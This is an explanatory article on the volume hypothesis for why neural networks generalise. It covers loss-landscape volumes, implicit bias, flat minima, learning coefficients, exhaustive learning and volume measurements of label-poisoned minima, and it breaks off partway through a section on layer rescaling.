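# The volume hypothesis for generalisation, and how the volume of loss minima changes with training data

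## What the volume hypothesis claims

The volume hypothesis is a proposed explanation of why neural networks perform well on data outside their training set. A large network can usually fit its training data in an enormous number of ways, some of which work on new data and some of which fail. According to the hypothesis, the ways that work take up far more volume in the space of possible networks than the ways that fail, so almost any reasonable procedure for fitting the data will find one that works. The more widely held explanation is that networks perform well on new data because of the training algorithm.

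### Parameters, loss and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights and biases, which are called parameters. An image classifier, for example, takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each possible class. A setting of all N parameters is a list of N numbers, so it is a point in an N-dimensional space called the parameter space.

The training loss measures how badly a given setting does on the training examples. For classification, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, write the standard version as

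L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(x, y)

where θ is the parameter setting, n is the number of training examples, and p_θ(x, y) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y for the input x. The sum runs over the training set. The loss is close to zero when the network puts nearly all its probability on the right answer every time. Test loss is the same average taken over examples held back from training, and test accuracy is the fraction of those examples that the network classifies correctly. A network generalises if its good performance on the training set carries over to the test set.

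The training loss is a function of the model's parameters and can be pictured as a landscape whose height is the loss. Each dataset has its own landscape, and adding a single example changes it everywhere.

Gradient descent starts from a random point and moves downhill in steps of the form θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old), where ∇L is the gradient (the direction of steepest increase in the loss) and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which takes less computation but adds noise. AdamW, a popular variant, uses running averages of past gradients to set a separate step length for each parameter, and shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The low-loss point where training ends is loosely called a minimum, and the "found minimum" for a dataset is the one that ordinary training reaches on it.

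### The puzzle

Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training examples. Huang and colleagues trained a network with 269,722 parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It fitted the training images perfectly and classified 92% of the test images correctly. They also trained a linear model with 298,369 parameters, whose inputs were pixel values and products of pairs of pixel values. It also fitted the training images perfectly, but it classified 49% of the test images correctly.

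Classical statistical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the class of available functions is limited enough. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe a natural way to extend this account to neural networks. The architecture may be able to express too large a class of functions for the guarantee to apply, but training may reach only a sufficiently limited subset of them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, undermined this idea by replacing every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and retraining the same networks with the same optimiser settings. One network, with 1,649,402 parameters, reached 100% training accuracy on both the true and the random labels. Its test accuracy was 85.75% with true labels and 9.78% with random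 labels, which is about chance level for ten classes. Neither run used weight decay or random cropping of the images, two common ways to reduce overfitting. If training could reach only a sufficiently limited set of functions, it should have failed to fit the random labels.

The same work shows that bad fits also exist for the true labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n inputs, where d is the number of values in each input. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, including the test set, and each image consists of 3,072 numbers. A network of this kind with 123,072 parameters can therefore label all 50,000 training images correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly. Ordinary training does not produce such a network, although the training loss does not rule it out.

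### Implicit bias and its rival

The usual answer is that gradient descent has an implicit bias: among the many settings that fit the data, it tends towards ones with some helpful property that the loss never mentions. There is a clean proof of this in a simple case. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, considered a linear classifier with weight vector w, on data that some flat boundary separates perfectly. Usually infinitely many boundaries do so. Under a standard loss such as the logistic loss, they showed that after t steps the weights take the form

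w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ gives the boundary with the largest margin, that is, the greatest distance to the nearest training example, and ρ(t) grows so much more slowly than log t that it stops affecting the direction. Gradient descent thus ends up at the maximum-margin boundary, though very slowly, and large margins come with known guarantees on test error. The bias belongs to the algorithm. Soudry and colleagues stress that a switch to an adaptive method such as Adam, the parent of AdamW, changes it.

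Much less is certain for realistic networks. In *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) reviews partial extensions to some deep networks but reports that the bias remains poorly understood for others, including the residual networks common in image recognition. Vardi also states the assumption that most solutions that fit the training data do not generalise well, which makes implicit bias seem necessary.

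According to the volume hypothesis, that assumption is false if "most" means most by volume. An early form of the idea is the conjecture in *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) that the landscape itself leads randomly initialised optimisers to good minima. Huang and colleagues then described the idea as a difference in volume between the regions around good and bad minima. Chiang, Ni and colleagues introduced the name in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2023. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) quote that paper's suggestion that neural networks may owe their implicit bias to differences in size between low-loss regions, because good solutions occupy the larger ones. "Implicit bias" here means any tendency to generalise that isn't explicitly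 imposed, whatever its source, while the rival explanation is specifically the implicit bias of gradient descent.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, give the most exact statement. Choose a prior, meaning a probability distribution over parameter settings, such as the one from which training draws its starting points. Choose also a loss threshold ε, and call a setting a fitting network if its training loss is below ε. The volume of a set G of parameter settings is then

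P(θ in G | L(θ) < ε) = P(θ in G and L(θ) < ε) / P(L(θ) < ε)

or in words, the fraction of all fitting networks, weighted by the prior, that belong to G. The hypothesis is that this fraction is much larger for the networks that generalise well than for those that do not. If the prior is uniform over a bounded box, the fraction is a ratio of ordinary volumes.

Guess and Check, a procedure named by Chiang and colleagues, draws parameter settings at random from the prior until one fits the training data. It uses no gradients. The network it returns follows exactly the distribution in the formula, so the volume hypothesis holds for a given prior and dataset if and only if Guess and Check generalises well with them.

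For volume to explain the results of ordinary training, and not only those of Guess and Check, training must land in different parts of the fitting region roughly in proportion to their size. Otherwise, gradient descent could miss the good networks even if they filled most of the region. Scherlis and Belrose distinguish a strong and a milder version of this requirement. In the strong version, training returns θ with a probability density proportional to ρ(θ) exp(−L(θ)), where ρ is the prior and L is the loss, so only the prior and the loss matter. They think this is probably false for real networks. In the milder version, which they find reasonable, the chance of ending up in a given low-loss region is proportional to the region's size under the prior, but the optimiser may favour some points over others inside it.

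The two explanations can also both be partly right. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attribute whatever quality Guess and Check achieves to the architecture and any advantage SGD has over it to the optimiser.

### Flat minima and the effect of dimension

The volume hypothesis is often discussed alongside a separate idea, the flat minima hypothesis, which claims that flat minima generalise better. A minimum is flat if one can change its parameters somewhat without raising the training loss much, and sharp if small changes raise the loss steeply. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the flat minima hypothesis in 1997, and it has two common justifications. The first is that one can write the parameters of a flat minimum with fewer digits without raising the loss much, which makes it in a sense a simpler description of the data. The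 second is that if small changes to the parameters leave the training examples correctly classified, the boundaries between classes probably lie well away from those examples, as in the maximum-margin case.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) define the volume hypothesis as the claim that gradient descent is biased towards minima with large volumes, and the flat minima hypothesis as the claim that such minima do better on test data. Only the two together explain generalisation. Either could be false while the other is true. For example, training might reliably find the largest minimum available, but that minimum might still do poorly on test data.

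Flatter minima are wider, and in N dimensions the volume of a region of a given shape grows as the Nth power of its width. A minimum twice as wide as another along every parameter therefore has 2^N times the volume, which is about 10^301 times for a tiny network with N = 1,000. In the network of 269,722 parameters that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a region just 1% wider in every direction would have more than 10^1,165 times the volume. They point out that a random search's chance of hitting a region depends on its volume, not its width, so two minima that look fairly similar in a two-dimensional picture can differ enormously in how easy they are to hit.

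The argument works only if the minima differ in width along a large share of the directions. If one minimum is twice as wide as another along ten directions and equally wide along the rest, its volume is only 1,024 times as large. The argument also compares individual minima, but a class of small minima can have a larger total volume than a class of large ones if it has enough members.

Flatness also depends on the scale of the weights. In many networks, one can multiply the weights of one layer by ten and divide those of the next by ten without changing any output, but a change of fixed size to a weight then has a different effect on the loss. Fan and colleagues note that the true volume of a low-loss region is also infinite, because this rescaling can continue without limit. Researchers deal with these problems by measuring perturbations relative to the size of the weights, or by replacing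 ordinary volume with probability under a Gaussian prior, which is always finite.

### Two things called volume

Work on the hypothesis uses the word "volume" for two different quantities.

One is local volume, the size of the low-loss region around one particular minimum. Fan and colleagues, who train mostly with AdamW, usually draw the edge of the region where the training loss reaches 0.1. Scherlis and Belrose define it formally: starting from a given parameter setting, include every point that one can reach along a straight line without the cost rising to a chosen threshold, and measure the resulting set under a uniform or Gaussian distribution. The cost can be the training loss. In most of their own work, though, it is the difference between the outputs of the altered network and those of the original, a stricter condition that requires the network to go on behaving in the same way.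 Test data play no part in either definition. One can compute the local volume of a minimum without knowing whether it generalises, and compare it with test accuracy afterwards. (Estimating such a volume in thousands of dimensions is a problem in itself, and the methods for it come with the first measurements.)

The other quantity is the volume share, which is the fraction of all fitting networks, anywhere in parameter space, that have a given test performance. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, use the term in this sense and note that the other two groups use it differently. They write g(A, Q) for the total volume of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. To test the hypothesis, they hold A at its maximum and look for the value of Q at which g is largest. They see a weakness in including test performance in the definition, because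 whether a network generalises depends on the data it is later tested on as well as on the training set. They therefore regard volume as a consequence of something more basic, a bias of the architecture towards simple functions.

A good minimum can be much larger than any bad one even though good networks occupy little of the total volume. Suppose that a landscape contains one good minimum with a local volume of 100 and a thousand bad ones with a local volume of 1 each, none of them overlapping. Good networks then occupy only 100/1,100 of the total, about 9%, and Guess and Check would return a bad network ten times out of eleven. If the one large minimum were bad and the thousand small ones good, good networks would occupy most of the volume although each good minimum is tiny. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the hypothesis could be true even where the minimum found is smaller than its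 competitors, so long as there are enough others like it.

The chance that gradient descent ends at a given minimum depends on that minimum's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the downhill path leads there. Neither of the quantities above measures this basin exactly, and most of it may lie at high loss. Huang and colleagues chose the region below a loss cutoff because its volume is feasible to compute. Such measurements bear on ordinary training only to the extent that minima with large low-loss regions also have large basins of attraction.

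### Three questions about data

In slides for the conference talk, titled *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues listed as future work whether a volume bias also exists with large datasets. Asking whether the volume goes up or down as the training set grows involves three separate questions.

Adding examples to the training set changes the loss landscape around a trained network, even when the network's parameters stay fixed. Does its local volume then grow, shrink or stay the same? This question is about a single point in parameter space, and it has an answer for any network, good or bad.

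Alternatively, one can train a new network at each dataset size, say on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and compare the local volumes of the minima that training finds. In this case both the network and the data change. The comparison must also specify the loss landscape, because one can measure each minimum on the data that produced it or measure all of them on the smallest dataset, and the two procedures may rank the minima differently.

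Another question is how the volume share of all good networks taken together, rather than the volume of individual minima, changes with more data. Of the three questions, only this one has an answer that refers directly to test performance, and that answer determines how well Guess and Check would do.

The answers can differ without contradiction. The volumes of networks that generalise well and networks that generalise poorly can both fall while the good networks' share rises, if the poor networks' volume falls faster. The minimum found on a large dataset can have a smaller volume than the one found on a small dataset even if no network's local volume changes, because training reaches a different minimum.

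## How adding data changes a volume, in formulas and small examples

Whether a volume must shrink as the training set grows, or can also expand, depends first on the criterion for counting a network as fitting the data. Some of the answers follow from the definitions alone.

### Zero error and summed loss

Suppose that a network fits if it classifies every training example correctly, and let F_n be the set of all parameter settings that fit the first n examples. A setting belongs to F_(n+1) only if it belongs to F_n and also gets example n+1 right. The sets are therefore nested, each inside the one before, and the total volumes obey

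V_0 ≥ V_1 ≥ V_2 ≥ …

Hertz, Krogh and Palmer (1991), in *Introduction to the Theory of Neural Computation*, picture learning as a process in which each example removes part of the remaining parameter space. An example may remove nothing, for instance if it duplicates an earlier one, but it can never add anything. If the labels come from a function that the network can compute, the parameter settings that compute exactly this function fit every example, so the remaining volume never falls below the volume of those settings.

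The same argument works for the summed loss, which is the total of the losses on individual examples. The standard classification loss is never negative, so adding an example cannot lower the total. If the threshold stays fixed, adding examples can remove settings from the low-loss region but cannot add any. The local volume of a fixed network cannot grow either, because a straight line that stays below the threshold with n+1 examples also stays below it with n.

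The minimum that training finds can have a larger volume after data is added, even when every region in the landscape shrinks. Suppose training on a small dataset reaches a minimum with a local volume of 1 and misses another with a local volume of 10. A new example then eliminates the smaller region and halves the larger one. Training on the enlarged dataset reaches the remaining minimum, whose local volume of 5 is five times that of the minimum found before.

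### Mean loss

Most experiments put the threshold on the mean loss, as defined in the previous section, and here the guarantee fails. A mean loss below ε is the same as a summed loss below nε, so every new example raises the permitted total by ε. At a point on the edge of the old region, where the mean loss is exactly ε, the new mean is

(nε + ℓ_new) / (n + 1)

where ℓ_new is the loss on the new example. This is below ε exactly when ℓ_new is below ε. The edge thus moves outwards wherever the new example has a loss smaller than the threshold, and inwards wherever its loss is larger.

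Suppose a model has one parameter w and one training example, whose loss is w². With a threshold of 0.1 on the mean loss, the low-loss region extends to |w| = √0.1, or about 0.316. Adding a second example whose loss is zero for every w changes the mean loss to w²/2, and the region then extends to √0.2, or about 0.447. The region is 41% wider even though the new example carries no information about w. In a model with 1,000 parameters, the same widening in every direction would multiply the volume by 2^500, roughly 10^150. If the threshold applied to the summed loss instead, the limit would have stayed at 0.316.

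With summed loss, the region can shrink even when the added example rules out no function that the original allowed. If the added example is a copy of the original, the summed loss becomes 2w² and the limit drops to 0.224, while the mean loss and its region stay the same.

Fan and colleagues note that more data is guaranteed to shrink a volume only if the loss is not divided by the number of examples. But in their experiments with image classifiers, volumes rarely grew, and they produced growth mainly by using unbalanced classes.

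A network can also have a mean loss below the threshold and still misclassify some examples. When it misclassifies an example, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that example is at least log 2, about 0.69. A network with a mean loss below 0.1 can therefore misclassify up to 14% of its training examples, which is more than 8,000 errors in 60,000 examples but none in six. So an experiment that uses a loss threshold can count quite a different set of networks as fitting the data than one that requires zero errors.

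### The volume of a quadratic minimum

Near many minima the loss looks like a bowl with parabolic sides. The Hessian, the N × N matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the shape of this bowl. Its eigenvalues h_1, …, h_N are the curvatures along N perpendicular axes, and a step of length x along axis i raises the loss by h_i x²/2. If the loss at the bottom is zero, the threshold ε lies at a distance of √(2ε/h_i) along that axis. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid with these radii, and the online primer *Hessian and Basin volume* uses this to approximate its volume:

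V = B_N (2ε)^(N/2) / √(h_1 h_2 ⋯ h_N)

where B_N is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in N dimensions. This is a local volume. Doubling every curvature divides it by 2^(N/2). The blogger beren adds that if eigenvalues vary at random from one minimum to the next, the volume ratios have a long-tailed distribution, and a few exceptionally flat minima should hold most of the volume.

Whether the volume shrinks as the number of examples n grows can depend on whether the loss is averaged or summed. Suppose the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and the same parameter setting has zero loss on all of them. Under mean loss, the Hessian is the average of the Hessians of the single examples, so it converges as n grows, and the volume approaches a constant. Under summed loss, each of the N eigenvalues is n times as large, so their product is n^N times as large and the volume falls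 as n^(−N/2). Once n is large, having ten times as much data divides the summed-loss volume of a model with 1,000 parameters by 10^500, while its mean-loss volume may hardly change.

The settling takes many examples in an overparameterised network. With squared loss, a single output and an exact fit, each example contributes curvature along only one direction in parameter space, so n examples leave at least N − n directions flat. A further example can add curvature along one of these. Suppose a model has two weights, both confined to the range from −1 to 1, and its only example has the loss w_1². With a threshold of 0.1 on the mean loss, the low-loss region is a strip of area 1.26. Add an example with the loss w_2², and the region becomes a disc of area 0.63, about half as large. The limit on w_1 has risen from 0.316 to 0.447, as in the one-parameter case, but the limit on w_2 has fallen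 from 1 to 0.447.

A more important reason the volume shrinks is that a trained network usually does worse on examples it was not trained on. If the loss at the bottom of the bowl is L_0 instead of zero, the formula holds with ε − L_0 in place of ε. When L_0 rises from 0.01 to 0.05 under a threshold of 0.1, with no change in curvature, the volume of a bowl with 1,000 parameters drops by a factor of about 10^128. As one adds fresh examples without retraining, the network's mean loss approaches its expected loss on new data, which test loss estimates. The local volume eventually disappears if this expected loss is above the threshold and tends to a positive constant if it is below, so under mean loss the local volume of a fixed network depends on how well the network generalises.

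### Flat directions and the learning coefficient

The Hessian formula gives an infinite volume when an eigenvalue is zero, because the radius in that direction is infinite. Zero eigenvalues are normal in deep learning. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, says that the Hessian near a trained network has far fewer nonzero eigenvalues than the network has parameters. Some of the causes are mundane. For example, Scherlis and Belrose found that several pixel positions are unused in a set of handwritten digits, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the network's outputs on those images. The primer's remedy is to add to every eigenvalue a small constant based on the weight decay and the spread of the starting weights. The volume is then finite, but it depends on the constant.

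Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed with tools from algebraic geometry, deals with flat directions more directly. It asks how the volume changes as the threshold becomes very small. For a bounded parameter space, Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0

where c is a constant and ε is the amount by which the loss may exceed its minimum. The loss here is the population loss, the expected loss over the whole distribution from which the data come. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m, the multiplicity, adds a logarithmic correction if it is larger than 1. In the quadratic case λ is N/2 and m is 1, in agreement with the Hessian formula. Each direction that is completely flat takes 1/2 off the exponent of an otherwise quadratic bowl.

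*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the same exponent around a single minimum and illustrates it with two losses. For w_1² + w_2², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For w_1² w_2⁴, the region is a cross whose area shrinks only as ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the disc has an area of 0.0003, while the part of the cross inside the square from −1 to 1 on each axis has an area of 0.76, out of the square's total of 4.

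To bring in the number of examples, the theory replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one. It weights each parameter setting by exp(−nL_n), where L_n is the mean training loss and nL_n is therefore the summed loss. Let Z_n be the total weight near a minimum θ*. As *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) sets out, for large n

−log Z_n = n L_n(θ*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder

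Apart from the loss at the minimum and the logarithmic correction, the weighted volume falls as n^(−λ). For a quadratic minimum, λ = N/2, so the rate is n^(−N/2). Flat directions make the decline slower. Furman and Lau (2024) write in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that λ sets "the rate at which additional data rule out parameters".

The first two terms can favour different minima. Suppose that one minimum has λ = 10 and a second has λ = 20 but a mean loss lower by 0.01. If their constants are equal and m is 1, the ratio of the first weighted volume to the second is n^10 exp(−0.01n). With 1,000 examples, the first is about 10^25 times as large. The two are equal at about 9,100 examples, and with 20,000 the second is larger by a factor of more than 10^43. Both volumes shrink as n grows. A network that fits the true pattern better can therefore account for a negligible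 share of the weighted volume on a small dataset and nearly all of it on a large one.

The rate of shrinkage is also directly linked to test loss. If Z_n now covers the whole parameter space, the average rise in −log Z_n from one more example equals the expected test loss of a Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions of all networks, weighted as in Z_n. Watanabe derives this identity, under which the λ log n term gives an excess test loss of about λ/n. When the learning coefficient λ is small, volume therefore shrinks slowly and fewer examples are needed to reach a given excess loss.

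The law describes only the limit of small thresholds and large datasets. It gives the exponent but not the constant c, which may differ by many orders of magnitude between two minima, so Scherlis and Belrose prefer to estimate the volume directly at the threshold of interest. Exact values of λ are also scarce. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites exact results for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers, but derives only upper bounds for three-layer networks. For other architectures, researchers estimate λ by random sampling near a minimum. Furman and Lau found that such estimates agree well with the known values for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

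### Exhaustive learning: how shares change

When the volume includes only networks with zero training error, V_(n+1)/V_n is the fraction of the remaining volume whose networks classify the next example correctly. Averaged over possible next examples, this fraction is the expected test accuracy of the network that Guess and Check returns. If randomly chosen networks that fit the training data are right 90% of the time, the next example removes 10% of the remaining volume on average.

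Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990), in *Exhaustive Learning*, built a theory of generalisation on this kind of counting, long before the volume hypothesis had its name. Call g the probability that a given network classifies a random new example correctly. It passes n independent examples with probability g^n. A class of networks with accuracy g and initial volume V_0(g) therefore has the average volume

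V_n(g) = V_0(g) g^n

after n examples. Let ρ_0(g) be the share of parameter space with accuracy g before training. Hertz and colleagues, who give the derivation in full, then arrive at the share after n examples,

ρ_n(g) = g^n ρ_0(g) / ∫ g′^n ρ_0(g′) dg′

Each training example multiplies the volume of each class by that class's accuracy, so more accurate classes shrink less and make up a larger share of the remaining volume. The whole learning curve (average accuracy as a function of n) depends only on ρ_0, which the architecture, the prior and the task determine before training.

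An example with two classes of networks shows how abrupt the result can be. Suppose that, at the start, networks with 70% accuracy make up nearly all the volume and networks with 99% accuracy make up one millionth of it.

| Examples | Volume, 70% class | Volume, 99% class | Share of 99% class | Expected accuracy of Guess and Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0001% | 70.0% |
| 20 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% | 70.0% |
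| 30 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3% | 70.9% |
| 40 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 51% | 84.9% |
| 50 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 97% | 98.2% |
| 60 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99.9% | 99.0% |

The two classes have equal volume at about 40 examples. At 60, the good class is about 1,000 times as large as the poor one, so the volume hypothesis, which was false for this task at 20 examples, is now true. By then the good class has lost almost half its original volume, and the total volume has fallen by a factor of nearly two million.

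The number of examples needed to overcome the initial handicap grows only with the logarithm of that handicap. If the good class started with a share of 10^−1,000, it would catch up after about 6,600 examples. The difference in accuracy matters more. Against a rival class with 98% accuracy, the good class in the table would need about 1,360 examples to overcome its millionfold handicap.

For large n, only the part of ρ_0 near perfect accuracy matters. According to Hertz and colleagues, the average error falls exponentially with n if there is a gap in accuracy between the perfect networks and the next best, and as 1/n if accuracies run continuously up to 100%. For example, if all accuracies from 0 to 100% initially have equal volume, the average error after n examples is 1/(n + 2), and the remaining volume is 1/(n + 1) of the original.

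Schwartz and colleagues tested the theory by enumerating small networks. One task was to decide whether a row of 9 to 11 binary inputs contained two or more separate clumps of ones. According to Hertz and colleagues, the curve computed from ρ_0 had the same shape as the one measured directly, including the exponential approach to perfect accuracy, but its values differed somewhat because of accumulated numerical errors. Enumeration is infeasible for large networks, and ρ_0 is known analytically only for very simple problems.

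### Where the averages can mislead

The factor g^n is an average over many possible training sets. In any one of them, a function keeps its entire volume if it agrees with all the labels and loses all of it otherwise. The smooth decline in the table is realistic only if each class contains many functions that make their mistakes on different inputs. If the 99% class consisted of a single function, 60 examples would eliminate it in 45% of training sets, and all the remaining volume would belong to poor networks.

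The formula for shares makes a further approximation by dividing one average volume by another, although the quantity of interest is the average of the ratio. This is accurate if the total volume is about the same for most training sets, which Hertz and colleagues expect as long as n is small compared with the number of possible inputs. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby checked the approximation against an exact theory for the perceptron, a network with a single layer of adjustable weights. It worked very well when some setting of the weights could reproduce the rule behind the labels exactly, but when none could, it generally gave the wrong shape of learning curve. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, later developed related ideas rigorously, with bounds that allow for sudden jumps in accuracy as well as gradual improvement.

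Even an exact share describes a random draw from the networks that fit the training data, whereas ordinary training may favour some regions over others. Hertz and colleagues think a suitable prior could account for part of this preference, but probably not all of it.

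## Networks trained on false labels: the first volume measurements

Ordinary training almost never produces a network that fits its training data but fails on new data. To compare the volumes of good and bad minima, researchers have therefore made bad ones by training networks to give wrong answers on part of the data. Most of the volumes they measured are local volumes.

### Making minima that fail

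*Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* introduced the trick of adding an "attack set", extra examples, all with wrong labels, that the network must fit along with the real training data. In one experiment, the real data were 512 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the attack set was the rest of the MNIST training images, falsely labelled. Networks with 3,781 parameters classified all 512 real images correctly with or without the attack set. The bad minima had much larger leading Hessian eigenvalues than the good ones. The product of these eigenvalues served as a rough inverse measure of volume, similar to the Hessian formula, but it describes only the curvature at the bottom of the region. For a network of about half a million parameters, even the eigenvalues took too much computation.

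Huang and colleagues measured the region itself. To produce bad minima, they trained on a poisoned loss:

L_β(θ) = −((1 − β)/n) Σ log p_θ(x, y) − (β/m) Σ log(1 − p_θ(x, y))

The first sum runs over the n training examples and is the ordinary training loss. The second runs over m poison examples, drawn from the same source, and approaches zero as the probability the network gives to their correct classes falls to zero. The poison factor β is the share of poison examples in each training batch, and raising it makes the final network worse on new data. A large enough network can bring both sums close to zero. Its ordinary training loss is then low, so it lies in the same loss landscape as a normally trained network and is an alternative that training could have reached.

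Ordinary training passes close to bad minima. Huang and colleagues trained a network on the swiss roll, a toy problem in which two classes of points form interlocking spirals in a plane, and recorded its parameters after every tenth pass through the data. Starting from each recorded point, they switched to the poisoned loss and quickly found a bad minimum nearby. All of these minima fitted the training points almost perfectly but had a test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. The ordinary run ended with a test accuracy of 98.5%.

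### Measuring a region from the inside

Huang and colleagues drew the edge of the low-loss region where the loss reaches 0.1, and estimated its volume in four steps:

1. Start at the minimum and choose a direction at random, with all directions in the N-dimensional space equally likely.
2. Move along it in a straight line until the loss reaches 0.1, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat this for 3,000 directions.
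4. Raise each distance to the power N, take the average, and multiply by the volume of a ball of radius 1.

As a formula,

V = B_N E[r^N], with B_N = π^(N/2) / Γ(1 + N/2)

where E stands for the average over directions, B_N is the volume of the unit ball and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. In two dimensions this amounts to cutting an area into thin slices, like a pie. A slice that reaches out to distance r has r² times the area of the same slice of a circle with radius 1, so the whole area is π times the average of r². In N dimensions the slices are narrow cones, and each has r^N times the volume of the same cone in the unit ball. Methods that use random samples to estimate an average in this way are called Monte Carlo methods.

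The procedure evaluates the loss repeatedly and doesn't need gradients or the Hessian. Fan and colleagues used 500 directions and estimated that measuring one volume requires 50,000 passes over the dataset.

### Poisoned minima have smaller volumes

On the swiss roll, the volume fell steadily as Huang and colleagues raised the poison factor and the test accuracy dropped. Pictures of the class boundaries suggest that the volume fell because a slight change to the bad network's parameters misclassifies many training points. These points sat on small islands of the correct class surrounded by the wrong one, or at the tips of narrow peninsulas, whereas the good network's boundary ran well clear of the training points.

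Huang and colleagues ran the larger test on Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a dataset of photographed digits, and used its 531,000 extra images as poison. They trained two networks with the same architecture, starting weights and settings, apart from the poison factor. Both classified every training image correctly, but the normal network reached a test accuracy of 97.1% and the poisoned one 28.2%. Across four runs at each of several poison factors, the regions around good minima had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of those around bad ones.

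The SVHN network had the same design as the CIFAR-10 network, which had 269,722 parameters. If it had about as many, radii only 9% longer would produce that volume ratio of 10^10,000. A systematic error of a few percent in the radii could therefore change the ratio by thousands of orders of magnitude.

Huang and colleagues also looked for a problem where the sensible solution should have a small volume. They placed red and blue points in concentric rings, which a circular boundary separates perfectly. With a wide gap between the inner rings, training consistently found the circle. When they narrowed the gap, so that a circle had to pass very close to many points, training found irregular boundaries that kept away from the more numerous blue points and picked out red ones individually. They did not report volumes for this problem, but the volume hypothesis predicts this outcome, which is bad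 for generalisation.

Fan and colleagues later repeated the poisoning experiment on the swiss roll and extended it to MNIST, with 6,000 real training images, and CIFAR-10, with 5,000. Poisoned minima were again smaller, and falsely labelled images amounting to about 3% of the real training set were enough to make a noticeable difference. A minor exception was that some CIFAR-10 runs with small amounts of poison gave minima no smaller than the normal one. Fan and colleagues attribute this to numerical error and to the low test accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks, which poison could not reduce much further. Some runs gave identical volumes, probably because the steps along each direction were too coarse.

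### Straight lines and long radii

The estimator counts only the points that a straight line from the minimum can reach without leaving the low-loss region. If the region curves, the estimator leaves out the part around the bend and so underestimates the volume.

A more serious problem is that each radius is raised to the power N. With 269,722 parameters, a direction whose radius is 0.1% longer than another's contributes about 10^117 times as much to the average, so the longest sampled radius in effect determines the estimate. Fan and colleagues point out that a small region can then look large because one random direction lines up by chance with a rare long axis. Their absolute volumes almost always rose when they sampled more directions, so only volumes measured with the same number of directions are comparable.

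Scherlis and Belrose show, however, that the estimate is right on average but, with high probability, millions of orders of magnitude too small. The average is right only because extremely rare directions have enormous values, and a sample of a few thousand directions almost never includes one.

Their analysis of an ellipsoid explains the shortfall. The true volume depends on the geometric mean of the radii along the N axes. But a random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and its squared radius is close to the harmonic mean of their squared radii, which the short axes dominate. For example, in a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half the axes and 10 along the other half, the geometric mean is 3.16, so the true volume is 3.16^1000 B_N. The radius in a typical random direction is only 1.41, which makes the estimate too small by a factor of about 10^352.

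An error like this can reverse a ranking. The ellipsoid is about 10^199 times as large as a ball of radius 2 in the same space, but from typical random directions it would appear to be 10^153 times smaller. Even the largest estimate from 3,000 directions would make up only a small part of the difference. A comparison of two minima is therefore safe only if their regions have similar shapes or if their volumes differ by more than any plausible error. Fan and colleagues argue that the differences in their experiments were large enough, and the trends in their measurements on growing datasets were the same with 50 directions as with 500.

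### Rescaling the layers

Parameter space also has no natural unit of length, because multiplying one layer's weights by a number α and dividing the next layer's by α can leave every output unchanged. The two earlier faults would remain even if it had one.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows how rescaling weights affects measures of flatness in networks with rectifier units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive values unchanged. Multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the second layer's by α leaves the network's outputs the same. However, it divides the loss curvatures for the first layer's weights by α² and multiplies those for the second layer's by α². A suitable α makes the largest curvature as high as one likes, so every good minimum has copies with the same outputs and test accuracy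 that are as sharp as any poisoned minimum.

Volume changes too, but by a different rule. If the two layers have n_1 and n_2 weights, rescaling multiplies the volume of any region by

α^(n_1 − n_2)

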